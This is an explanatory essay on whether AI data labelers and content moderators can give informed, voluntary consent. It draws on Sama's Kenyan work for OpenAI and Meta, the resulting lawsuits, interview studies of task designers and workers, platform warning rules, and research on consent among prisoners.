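| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for junior labelers, up to $2 for those who checked their work | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74, without specifying which jobs paid the most |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had access only to group sessions | Sama: licensed therapists held individual and group sessions and were available at any time |
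| Refusing a task | One worker said managers repeatedly denied requests for individual counseling; none described a right to refuse | OpenAI: it understood that workers could opt out without a penalty |

The dispute over workload matters because the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A labeler had nearly eight minutes for each one by Sama's figure, but only about two at 250 a shift, with little time to recover before the next. All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child, and said, "That was torture."

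Junior labelers earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The bonus made up 29% of the $240 total, excluding any commission for speed and accuracy. Labelers took home $1.32 an hour after tax. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, but that may not be directly comparable with an after-tax figure.

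OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, or $112.50 for a nine-hour shift, of which a junior labeler took home about $12. Sama replied that the rate also covered its offices, benefits, team leaders and quality analysts. Sama's costs are not public, so we can't work out how the company and its workers divided the gain, as we could in Esther's case, where the firm's costs were known. The gap between $112.50 and $12 doesn't by itself prove that Sama took an unfair share.

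OpenAI's understanding that workers could opt out matters more for consent. If labelers could decline any passage without losing anything, staying on the project would be fairly good evidence that they agreed to the work. But when the project ended, most workers moved to other tasks that didn't pay the $70 bonus. If labelers who opted out also lost the bonus, refusing would have cost them more than a quarter of their monthly pay.

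### How the work ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that it canceled all its work for OpenAI once its East African staff raised concerns. OpenAI replied that it had never wanted images of child abuse, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it had not opened the images.

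Four Sama employees said managers gave workers another reason for the decision, TIME's February 14 investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after the article, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations may be true. Sama delivered its last labels to OpenAI in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end, and OpenAI said the work was worth about $150,000 rather than the planned $200,000.

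At a meeting in late February, Sama's human resources staff told the labelers that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. One worker recalled, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Some lost their jobs altogether. This is evidence for the argument, familiar from the sweatshop debate, that removing a bad job can hurt the people who hold it. These workers knew by then what the texts contained, and at least some wanted to continue. Their reply doesn't show that they knew this when they started, or that they thought the pay and counseling were adequate.

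In 2023, four people who had worked on the project petitioned the Kenyan government to investigate Sama. They told of reading about rape, necrophilia, child abuse and bestiality, and said nobody had properly warned them how brutal the material would be, Futurism reported. The article puts their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, the same range Sama had given TIME, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's figures.

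If the petitioners are right, their consent on the first day was invalid for the same reason as that of Esther, who learned what the texts contained only after signing. Their petition is only an allegation, but a job advertisement, contract or training slides could help settle the matter. The petition also doesn't show what the other thirty or so workers understood, since recruiters may have told some people more than others.

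Richard Mathenge, who worked on the same project, told TIME, "We were dealing with serious trauma." In May 2023 he was one of 150 African workers who voted to form a union. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, the union's members had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

### Facebook moderators in the Kenyan courts

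Most of the Kenyan lawsuits concern content moderation rather than data labeling. Moderators decide whether material such as a video of a murder may stay on Facebook, while labelers use the same kind of material to produce examples for a model. Both jobs may give workers the same nightmares, but the moderators' cases cannot establish what Sama told the people who labeled text for OpenAI.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. The lawsuit alleges that job advertisements hid the nature of the work from people who moved to Nairobi from other African countries, and that Sama fired Motaung for trying to organize a union, according to the news site Zeale. In March 2023 about 185 moderators filed a separate lawsuit over losing their jobs, after Sama stopped doing moderation work and Meta switched to another contractor,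 Majorel. They allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

In April 2023 a labor court judge rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not try it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In an interim ruling that June, the court found that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, partly because they used its software and followed its performance targets, as DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* explains. The court ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care but later declined to hold it in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the case over the dismissals could go to trial in Kenya, DW reported.

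These rulings decided whom the moderators could sue and where, not whether anyone had deceived them or made them ill. The June ruling still bears on consent. A company that designs the task, supplies the software and measures each worker's speed knows best what the worker will see. If it counts as an employer, it has more reason to make sure workers get a warning, and it can't so easily leave that to its contractor.

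The moderators have described the job much as OpenAI's labelers did, though their pay was higher. Some told the Associated Press that they watched horrific content eight hours a day for 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. They accused Sama of doing little to provide professional counseling. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta has said it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and to have trained practitioners on site.

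The moderators have also filed medical evidence. More than 140 were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety or depression, and 81% of them had severe PTSD symptoms, according to *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*. Some reported substance misuse, paranoia and broken marriages. Court filings described in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* link these illnesses to footage of terrorism, murder and child sexual abuse.

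The percentage applies only to the moderators whom doctors examined. If doctors examined 140 people, about 113 had severe symptoms. Even if every other claimant was well, that would be about 60% of the 185, too many to dismiss as a few unusually sensitive people. But ill people have more reason to join a lawsuit than healthy people. Some moderators had also come from countries at war, so researchers would need to compare the moderators with similar people who did other work to find out how much of the illness the job caused.

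The validity of the workers' consent depends on whether Sama told them about the risk before they accepted it, and whether they could leave once they felt themselves becoming ill. Severe illness doesn't prove that consent was invalid, because a person can knowingly accept a risk that later comes true, as a soldier or a surgeon might.

### Kenya at the end of 2026

Settlement talks broke down in late 2023. In February 2026 the labor court postponed its rulings in both Motaung's case and the dismissal case (Capital News, *Kenya: Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*, 2026). Two months later the court reportedly ruled in favor of 187 former moderators (Ground News, *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators*, 2026). It is unclear whether this ruling found the companies liable or settled a narrower point.

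Reports differ on the size of the claim. DW gives $1.6 billion, while the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre gives 25.9 billion shillings, about $200 million. In August 2026 another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that one of them, called MAE in the court papers, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not comply.

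By then Sama had lost Meta, its most important client. Sama had stopped moderating content in March 2023 but continued to label AI data for Meta, including footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026 Swedish journalists reported that Sama's workers were seeing private recordings, some of which showed people having sex. Meta ended the contract about two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama then announced that it would lay off 1,108 people, Newsday reported.

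One of them appears in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) under the pseudonym Grace. She had worked for Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax, which she said "wasn't really enough but it was something". She said that after the Swedish report appeared, Sama began looking for the journalists' sources and threatened to "deal with" them. Sama offered the dismissed workers counseling, but Grace did not trust counselors who had lunch with senior managers. Neither Sama nor Meta answered Arends's questions.

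Grace's account concerns AI labeling rather than moderation, and it shows how hard it can be to get honest testimony from current workers. Those who see something disturbing may stay silent because they expect the company to punish them. They may also expect that speaking out would lose their colleagues the contract. Grace says workers heard that Meta left because of the Swedish report.

Sama began to liquidate in November 2026 and blamed the lawsuits in a letter to its creditors, according to Perrigo (2026), *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. If Sama has little money left, the moderators may collect little from a judgment against it alone, so whether Meta was also their employer matters much more to them.

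The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that studies technology companies in Africa, made a similar point in a statement that month (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). It argued that workers now have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefited from their work stays out of the dispute. It called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. More than 100 former workers were still seeking redress, according to *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa).

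Labelers have also formed their own organization, the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to the strictest non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told 404 Media that he spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, then worked a second job impersonating sex chatbots in conversations with real people. He then developed insomnia and PTSD, and lost the ability to have sex with his wife. His testimony matters because it describes AI labeling rather than social-media moderation, but it comes from one person, who later became a campaigner.

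Joan Kinyua, the association's president, told Arends that someone working directly for Meta would get good pay and protection from harm. Kinyua also said that technology companies follow labor law where governments take it seriously, and that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow". The court orders against Meta suggest that Kenyan law does give workers some protection. But moderators who sued in 2023 were still in court three years later, which is a long time to go without wages or treatment.

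### Larger interview studies and the people they miss

Fairwork (2025) interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda to find out whether such complaints are common, and scored the company on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama first scored 0 out of 10 in 2023, then 5 after promising 24 changes. In 2025 it scored 3, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of those changes.

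Sama had stopped doing content moderation before Fairwork's first assessment, so the interviews provide more evidence about pressure on workers than about harmful content. The company gave no permanent contracts. Between contracts, workers waited on the "bench" for another project, without wages or benefits. Some feared they would not get another contract if they complained. One worker recalled that when workers asked for higher pay or shorter hours, managers answered, "You have a choice; you can quit."

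That answer treats the right to quit as proof that workers accept the conditions, but for many of them quitting meant going without an income. Sama's minimum salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. This was above the legal minimum, but the company's calculation of a living wage left out food for a worker's dependents. Like Esther, Michael, a 30-year-old labeler, could hardly afford to quit. He described borrowing money to get from one month to the next.

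Some workers also told Fairwork that they felt pressured to work unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. If they were threatened, this comes closer to coercion on Wertheimer's account than the original job offer did, because threatening to fire someone for refusing to work without pay plausibly wrongs them. Sama responded by changing its policy to count compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions as paid time.

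Sama refused Fairwork access to its offices and did not allow a survey of all its staff. Fairwork instead found people through unions, worker organizations, scholars and a public call on social media. It did not seek a representative sample. It withheld points when it lacked evidence that Sama met a standard, so Sama's score of 3 out of 10 doesn't mean that it violated the other seven standards.

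The labor rights organization Equidem interviewed 113 content moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). It recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health, including depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts. Because the study combined moderators with labelers, it can't provide a separate rate of harm for people who train AI. Many others declined to be interviewed, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

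Data workers in rich countries report money troubles too. TechEquity, a campaign group, and the Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed about 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Their median pay was $15 an hour, 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The survey suggests that labelers in a wealthy country can find it hard to turn down work. It is weaker evidence that they find the work traumatic, because most data work does not involve violence or abuse.

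The findings of all these studies depend on who comes forward. Suppose an outsourcing firm has 1,000 labelers, 60 of whom are severely distressed. A union asks for volunteers to interview, and 30 of the distressed workers and 10 of the others respond. Three quarters of the interviewees would be severely distressed, compared with 6% of the workforce. Workers who tolerate the job, or are proud of keeping children safe, would hardly appear.

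Testimony can also understate distress. If the 60 distressed workers have all signed non-disclosure agreements and fear losing their next contract, perhaps only two will talk. A survey run by the company may have the same problem, since workers may not trust it to keep their answers secret. The best remedy would be for researchers to draw a random sample of current and former workers from the company's records and keep their answers confidential. Sama refused to allow a company-wide survey, which ruled out anything close to this.

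Testimony is much stronger evidence on other matters. A few payslips are enough to prove what Sama paid those workers, and a signed contract proves what someone agreed to on paper. If four people separately describe the same nine-hour shifts, the shifts probably took place. Only a worker can explain how it felt to read such texts all week, or why they kept coming back. A developer that wants to know whether its labelers could really refuse a task would learn more from interviewing them than from a contractor's assurance.

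### Migrants whose job decided where they could live

Many of the people who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi were not Kenyan. Sama recruited people from across the continent because Facebook needed moderators who understood their languages. Hellerstein (2023) interviewed one of these moderators, identified by the pseudonym Wabe, for *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. Wabe had taught science to university students in Ethiopia before he joined Sama.

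The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over the dismissals allege that migrants who lost their jobs would have to leave Kenya. If that is right, migrants who quit could lose their home as well as their wages, and those from a country at war might have to return to danger. The content was clearly harmful, and workers from a war zone could end up watching violence from their own country.

Misleading job advertisements, which Motaung alleges, would make this problem worse. For example, a teacher might give up a job in another country, move to Nairobi for what the recruiter calls customer support, and discover in the first week that the job is watching killings. The teacher can resign, but the old job has been filled, the move has used up their savings, and their right to stay in Kenya may depend on the new employer. Telling workers the truth in the first week cannot make up for hiding it before they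 left home. An honest description before the move would help much more, as would a paid ticket home for anyone who changes their mind.

Governments could also reduce the pressure on migrants to stay in these jobs by giving them visas that allow a few months to find another employer. Migrants would then have a chance to quit without leaving the country. This would not change the low pay or the content itself, but those who stayed would at least have been able to look for other work.

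### Refugees and Venezuelans

Refugees may have permission to live in a country but not to take most jobs there. Phil Jones's *Work Without the Worker* (2021) describes people in Dadaab, a large refugee camp in Kenya, and in the Shatila camp in Lebanon who do small digital tasks for technology companies. Kenya has long restricted movement out of its camps, and Lebanon bars refugees from many professions. Online labeling can get around both barriers because refugees can do it from inside the camps.

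Refugees have few other jobs to turn to, which makes labeling more valuable to them and harder to give up. The tasks Jones describes, such as tagging images and transcribing audio, were not violent. Some charities and social enterprises offer refugees this kind of work as a way to earn money and learn skills. One is Humans in the Loop in Bulgaria, whose working conditions Fairwork has assessed. The same arrangement would be much more troubling if the client began sending descriptions of torture, because refugees would find it hard to quit and some of them have survived torture.

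Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in *How the AI industry profits from catastrophe* (2022), for MIT Technology Review, that Venezuela's economic collapse gave labeling platforms a large supply of educated people with internet connections and almost worthless salaries. By mid-2018, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered on two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up about three quarters of their workforce. Payment in dollars attracted workers because inflation was destroying the value of the local currency.

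Oskarina Fuentes Anaya began labeling for the data company Appen as a student, to earn extra money before starting a career in the oil industry. Then her country's economy collapsed and the side job became her living. She moved to Colombia, where a chronic illness kept her mostly at home and she depended on tasks that could appear at any hour. Nobody confined her, and she had left the country whose crisis had pushed her into the work, but she had no comparable job to go to and lost money whenever she missed a task.

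Most of the work Hao and Hernández describe was ordinary annotation, such as labeling data for self-driving cars, so their report is evidence of workers' dependence rather than of their exposure to harmful content. The platforms did not cause Venezuela's inflation, so on the standard accounts of coercion they did not coerce anyone by offering dollars. Even without a threat, though, they could pay people less than they would have had to in a healthy economy, which is the kind of advantage that theories of exploitation describe.

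### Students who needed an internship to graduate

Viola Zhou and Caiwei Chen reported in *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (Rest of World, 2023) that Chinese vocational schools sent students to data-labeling companies for internships they had to complete to graduate. A student who quit could lose the diploma as well as the small wage.

This is a clearer case of pressure than Fuentes's, because an identifiable institution controls the penalty. It fits what Hatton calls status coercion. Whether the school wrongs its students is a separate question. Some required practical training is normal, and a student nurse cannot reasonably complain about having to work on a ward, but it is harder to defend making students of an unrelated subject do months of routine labeling, especially if the school or the company profits from it.

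The labeling work in Zhou and Chen's article was tedious but did not involve violent material. A company that needed Chinese speakers to sort threats or sexual material could, however, recruit through the same schools. Many of the students would be teenagers, and a signed internship agreement would be weak evidence that they were willing, since refusing to sign could keep them from graduating. A school could remove most of that pressure by letting students switch at any point to another placement that counted equally toward the diploma.

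## Interview studies of what labelers are told before they agree

Kenyan labelers say nobody properly warned them about the material. Interviews with people who write labeling tasks help explain how this can happen without anyone intending to deceive them.

To make an informed choice, a labeler would need to know:

- what kind of content the task contains and how much of it, since one violent message in a hundred makes for a very different day from sixty
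- what the work may do to them, such as causing nightmares or bringing back memories of an assault
- who the client is and what the labels are for, because someone might read threats to make a chatbot safer but not to help a government censor its critics
- what support is available, and whether the counselor reports to the employer
- what happens if they skip a message or stop, including whether they lose pay or get fewer tasks later

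### How task designers judge harm

For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and 7 from universities. All but one worked in the United States. The tasks they designed included labeling hate speech and graphic violence, and writing prompts meant to make a model misbehave.

While planning a task, the designers estimated how much distress workers could tolerate. One assumed that regular internet use had hardened most of them, so they were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another reviewed the material with colleagues and agreed on how severe it could be. A third decided whether to warn workers based on what share of the content was negative. These were mostly intuitions, and the designers rarely checked them with workers. Even if regular internet use hardens people to insults, the assumption might be badly wrong for someone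 who has survived the kind of attack a message describes.

Task designers also differed in how they warned workers. One, a data analyst, thought an accurate task description was enough. Another told workers there might be "sensitive or controversial material", which could describe both a tax debate and a lynching. Others named hate speech, and one warned that the task might cause "fear and depression". Some designers asked for consent at the start and again partway through. One told workers they could leave at any time without harming themselves, but those who left early lost their pay.

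After a task had run, some designers looked for signs of distress in short answers or unfinished work. One had stopped asking for feedback because they believed a comment box encouraged people to exaggerate their complaints. Another read the comments and learned that a worker blamed the task for PTSD. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end, so workers who quit because of the content never saw it. One designer got around this by adapting a survey tool to question people as they left.

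Employers did little to make the warnings more consistent. At one company, a department reviewed every task before release, but other designers described guidelines that nobody enforced, and one reused a supervisor's template. Ethics boards had exempted the academics' projects from the stricter rules for human-subjects research, and companies often have no such board. Whether a labeler got a useful warning therefore depended largely on who had written the task.

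### Why designers thought warnings would harm the data

Many designers feared that a detailed warning would drive workers away or influence their answers. An academic who studied bias in job advertisements worried that people would look for bias once they knew the subject, and treated content warnings as a last resort in some studies. Another designer used vague wording to avoid priming workers. A third chose not to use Prolific's filter for sensitive tasks because the study needed people who would react to the content, which meant recruiting those the task was most likely to upset.

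Warning people about the content can skew who takes part. If 1,000 people read a warning about descriptions of rape and 300 decline, many of them survivors, then survivors will be underrepresented among the labelers. Omitting the warning would bring in more survivors' judgments, but it would deny them the choice to decline. A designer who needs their views could recruit them openly and offer better pay and support.

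The worry that warnings prime labelers is less convincing for most safety labeling. A labeler whose options include "violence" already knows that some of the messages will be violent. A warning can add that some describe strangling without revealing which messages the designer considers threats.

Some designers believed that warnings improved their data. They thought honesty gave them a better reputation among workers and that unprepared people might answer a painful question with a single word. Qian and colleagues call the choice between disclosure and data quality a false one, and note that little research shows that disclosure does harm. The designers' belief in its benefits also rested on experience rather than measurement. A designer could test whether warnings help or harm the data by randomly giving half the workers a detailed warning, then comparing how many accept the task and how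 they label the same messages.

Most of the designers worked in universities, research groups or small organizations, and they described their own conduct. Large outsourcing firms may handle warnings differently.

### What labelers, designers and platforms wanted

For a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 platform representatives. A researcher met each person separately for about an hour so that workers could speak freely. Participants described past tasks and suggested changes to mock-ups of warnings and filters.

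Many workers wanted specific warnings. One had abandoned a task because the content was too "brutal", and another had been upset by a task that carried no warning. The designers disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One took it to mean private information about the workers, while another thought of the nudity and drug warnings on Netflix, so even careful designers could put different warnings on the same task. A platform representative suggested giving workers the odds of seeing harmful content, such as 1 in 100. At that rate, someone who sorts 300 messages a day could expect about three harmful ones.

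Few workers remembered a platform asking about their limits when they signed up. One thought that a worker who said no should never see such content again. Another thought this almost impossible because explicit material appeared so often. A platform representative acknowledged that a sign-up question gives the company "some cover". Workers also disagreed about filters that hide sensitive tasks. Some preferred to judge each task by its warning because a filter might reduce their work, but one cared more about mental health than about losing tasks. Designers feared that filters would leave them with too few participants.

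People don't always know their limits in advance. One worker realized only after seeing a violent fight that they never wanted to watch anyone get injured again. Workers therefore need to be able to change the answers they gave at sign-up and to leave during a task. Another worker had become distressed partway through a task but felt they had "no option than to complete it". Several wanted partial pay if they left a task because of its content. One designer agreed, since unfinished work could still provide useful data.

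The groups also disagreed over who should control the warnings. Designers wanted the final say, and one disliked the idea of software that "scanned or judged" their wording. Workers wanted platforms to hold designers responsible for poor warnings. A platform representative was interested in sorting tasks automatically by topic but said that production deadlines left little time for testing.

Some workers proposed $30 to $50 an hour for this work, while one was earning $12.50. Designers worried that higher pay would tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warning. One suggested not advertising the extra money, but that would withhold another fact relevant to the decision. The sessions can't show how common these views are. The participants lived in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and the researchers found most of them through referrals. People who had left the work in distress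 were probably underrepresented.

### Platform warnings and their gaps

According to Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?*, study designers must now choose between two broad warnings, one for sensitive topics and one for explicit or disturbing content. They can leave the form's keywords blank, but Prolific expects keywords such as "graphic injuries" for disturbing material. It may pause a study that lacks a warning. Designers may conceal a study's purpose from participants who have agreed to deception, but not the type of content.

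Prolific also lets designers limit a study to people who have said they are willing to see "harmful, graphic or upsetting content". The screening question doesn't mention sexual material, so someone who agreed with car crashes in mind may then receive a pornographic task. Prolific therefore tells designers to name sexual content separately, but the protection depends on designers doing so.

Mechanical Turk had a cruder system, in which workers obtained an "adult" qualification by confirming that they were over 18 and willing to view potentially offensive content. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* applied it to both violence and nudity, so workers couldn't use it to say they were comfortable with nude photographs but not with beheadings. Amazon's *Acceptable Use Policy* also required designers of adult tasks to put a fixed warning in the title and block previews for workers without the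 qualification. Previews were on by default, so a designer who forgot to block them could expose people who had never agreed to see such content. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, but other platforms could easily repeat its mistake of using one label for all offensive content.

### When a contractor gives the warning

A developer that hires labelers through a contractor may never speak to them. *SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from Korea Telecom, describes a Korean safety dataset with 17,278 prompts and 35,615 responses. Paid workers helped write prompts and score responses. The prompts include questions about how to prepare for suicide by poisoning and where to buy a gun secretly.

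Korea Telecom instructed the contractor to tell workers that the data might contain harmful content and that its purpose was AI safety. The contractor set the pay and didn't have to tell the researchers anything about the workers' characteristics. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such work can be distressing, and they used a language model to write some of the responses to reduce workers' exposure. But their ethics statement doesn't cover what the contractor actually told the workers. Korea Telecom could have checked by asking for the recruitment notice and speaking confidentially to a few workers.

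The table compares these arrangements with what a labeler would need to know.

| Information | Prolific's rules | Amazon's adult-content rules | Han and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | Specific keywords expected | One general label | "Harmful content" |
| Amount | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Likely effects | Whether the content could upset people | Not required | Not mentioned |
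| Purpose | Can wait until afterward if workers accept deception | Not required | AI safety |
| Support | Links after the task | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Cost of stopping | No penalty for skipping generative AI tasks | Not required | Not mentioned |

### Harmful work assigned after hiring

Even an accurate job description can become outdated when a manager changes the job. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Junior staff often did the testing. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and on a government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers who defended the system.

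A woman at an e-commerce company said that most of the people testing AI-generated pornography there were men when she joined. Men who found the material uncomfortable moved to other work or left, and managers gradually replaced them with women, whom they considered more "stable". A manager had said the work harmed men's physical health. Her account covers one company, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so it can't show how common the practice is. It is also unclear whether the women could have refused.

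Someone who agrees to test a shopping assistant for bias has not agreed to spend months looking at pornography. A manager who wants to reassign them needs to explain the new material and ask again. Asking is meaningful only if they can refuse and keep their job, and if the manager doesn't then pass the work to whoever is least able to object. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health.

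### Whether warnings reduce distress

Experiments suggest that content warnings don't make disturbing material easier to bear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarizes a meta-analysis in which Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the results of earlier studies. They found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand without reducing their distress or making them less likely to view the material. *Do "trigger warnings" work?*, a newsletter article, describes six experiments in which researchers randomly assigned 1,394 people to receive a warning or not. The warnings didn't reduce negative emotions afterward.

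These results undermine the idea that a warning protects labelers psychologically, so a company can't use one to replace counseling, breaks or blurred images. But a warning can still be worth giving because labelers need to know the risks in order to consent. Patients need to know the risks of surgery for the same reason, even though knowing them doesn't make the operation hurt less.

The finding that warnings don't put people off is weak evidence that the designers' fear of losing workers is unfounded, because choosing whether to look at a disturbing picture differs from choosing whether to take on a month of paid labeling. The anxiety that warnings cause is a real drawback, but a labeler who feels anxious on reading the warning and turns the job down avoids the content altogether.

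### Informed workers who cannot afford to refuse

Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls depending on Mechanical Turk for full-time work after a serious illness in 2015 forced Kauffman to work from home. Defenders of the site suggested that workers chose to accept low pay. Kauffman replies, "I had no meaningful choice." Kauffman is objecting to pay rather than violent content, but a better description of the tasks would not have provided another job that Kauffman could do from home.

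A warning about violent messages has the same limit. A labeler can fully understand it and, like Esther, take the job only because the rent is due. That choice isn't voluntary on Olsaretti's account.

The rules for stopping can also pressure labelers to continue. Suppose a task pays $6 for 60 messages, and after 45 of them a labeler reaches a description of a child's murder and wants to stop. If the task pays per message, she keeps $4.50 and gives up the remaining $1.50. If it pays only on completion, she gets nothing. The second rule penalizes her for withdrawing consent, and it is harder to defend if the warning never mentioned children. Even with partial pay, she may worry that an unfinished task will lower her rating and lose her future work.

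A platform representative in the design sessions proposed letting workers answer either one harmful question or five extra harmless ones for the same pay. Workers could then avoid harmful content without losing money, though the work would take longer. The option would also require a steady supply of harmless tasks, and one worker had noticed that sensitive ones were becoming more common.

### How non-disclosure agreements keep workers uninformed

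Other workers are often the best source of information about a job. Workers on Mechanical Turk discussed task designers on Reddit and on Turkopticon, an independent review site. A worker in the design sessions valued leaving reviews so the next person would know what to expect.

A non-disclosure agreement can stop former labelers from telling applicants what the work is like. If an outsourcing firm hires 40 labelers a month and ten leave within two weeks, those ten know what new applicants most need to hear. But if they have all signed a broad agreement, applicants can safely ask only the recruiter, who has places to fill. People who sign before seeing the content are in a particularly bad position, because they can quit on the first morning but may still be afraid to tell a doctor, or even their family, why they can't sleep.

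Secrecy also makes warnings harder to study. Company policy barred some participants in the design sessions from discussing their own tasks, so the researchers gave them sample tasks. The interviews therefore show more about open platforms than about confidential projects at large developers, where many labelers see the worst material.

Companies have good reasons for some confidentiality. Messages may identify victims, and publishing a successful attack on a model could help others repeat it. An agreement could forbid workers to copy messages, name the people in them or reveal such attacks, but let workers describe the kind of content, the hours, the pay and the effects on their health. A firm that wants to keep its sample messages private can ask applicants to sign an agreement covering only the samples, then let them read a few before they decide whether to take the job.

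## Measurements of consent under confinement and payment

Labelers who get a detailed warning about what a job involves may still not feel free to turn it down, or the pay may stop them from thinking about the risks. Researchers have studied both problems in medicine by asking prisoners why they joined studies and by offering volunteers different amounts of money. The results are mostly reassuring, but nearly all concern a single study or decision rather than a job.

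### Whether prisoners felt pressured to join research

In *Coercion and informed consent in research involving prisoners*, Moser, Arndt and colleagues (2004) compared 30 mentally ill prisoners with 30 healthy people. They described an imaginary drug trial to each person and tested their capacity to decide whether to take part. All the healthy people and 29 of the prisoners had adequate capacity, though the prisoners scored lower on two aspects of it. The prisoners were both mentally ill and confined, so the comparison can't show which lowered their scores. Tests of mental functioning predicted capacity much better than psychiatric symptoms did, and people who did badly on these tests also seemed more susceptible to coercion. A prison that used diagnoses to decide who needed extra protection could therefore overlook some of the people most at risk.

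The prisoners took part in research mainly to avoid boredom, meet someone new, help society and appear cooperative in the hope of better treatment. Moser and colleagues concluded that prison may have influenced their decision without coercing anyone. The hope of better treatment is the most worrying reason, because a prisoner who expects officers to reward cooperation may also expect them to resent a refusal.

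*Voluntary Consent in Correctional Settings* (Edens, Epstein and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of over 600 men and women from prisons and community corrections facilities in Texas and Florida. Participants read about a hypothetical research project and answered questions about coercion in general and particular influences, such as pressure from other inmates or inducements from staff. On average, they reported relatively little that would stop them from deciding voluntarily. But an average can hide a minority under severe pressure. If 540 of 600 people rated the pressure as 1 out of 5 and the other 60 rated it as 5, the average would be only 1.4. People also feel freer to decide about an imaginary study than about a real one that an officer wants them to join.

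Paul Christopher, a psychiatrist at Brown University, asked 70 prisoners from six real studies to rate their agreement with statements about taking part (Christopher and Lidz, 2015, *Prisoner Participation in Psychiatric-related Research*). None had felt threatened into enrolling, and only one had felt pressured by someone. This is good evidence that threats were rare in these studies, but 70 people are too few to show that they never happened. Even if 4% of such participants had been threatened, a random sample of 70 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

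One of the 70 prisoners felt taken advantage of, two felt exploited, and all but one thought prisoners should have more access to research. A companion paper, *Exploitation of prisoners in clinical research* (Christopher, Stein and Johnson, 2016), also analyzed the views of 70 prisoners from six studies, so it probably describes the same people. A minority agreed with statements suggesting potential exploitation, but the researchers found the answers reassuring on balance.

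Prisoners may feel differently about prison jobs than about medical research. *Developing an ethical framework for the recruitment of people who inject drugs* explored how to recruit people in custody for HIV research, and 3 of its 21 participants mentioned low pay for prison work as a sign that the whole system was exploitative. Labeling data in prison would be a prison job, so it might cause the same resentment even among people who are glad to join medical research.

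### Pressure to stay out of a study

Christopher and colleagues also interviewed 55 prisoners who had joined trials on addiction, depression or behavior that risks HIV infection. Evans (2017) reports in *Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns* that none described being coerced into a study, and 43 explicitly said they had not been. Most recalled researchers telling them, sometimes repeatedly, that they could decline without any effect on their time in prison.

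To Christopher's surprise, some had felt pressure not to enroll. Seventeen said that relatives, friends or other prisoners had discouraged them, and 16 had overheard officers criticizing the study. Six worried that medical staff who disliked the research would treat them worse for joining. Sixteen described threats to their privacy, such as being called over a loudspeaker to collect their medication, which could reveal to everyone that they had a drug problem.

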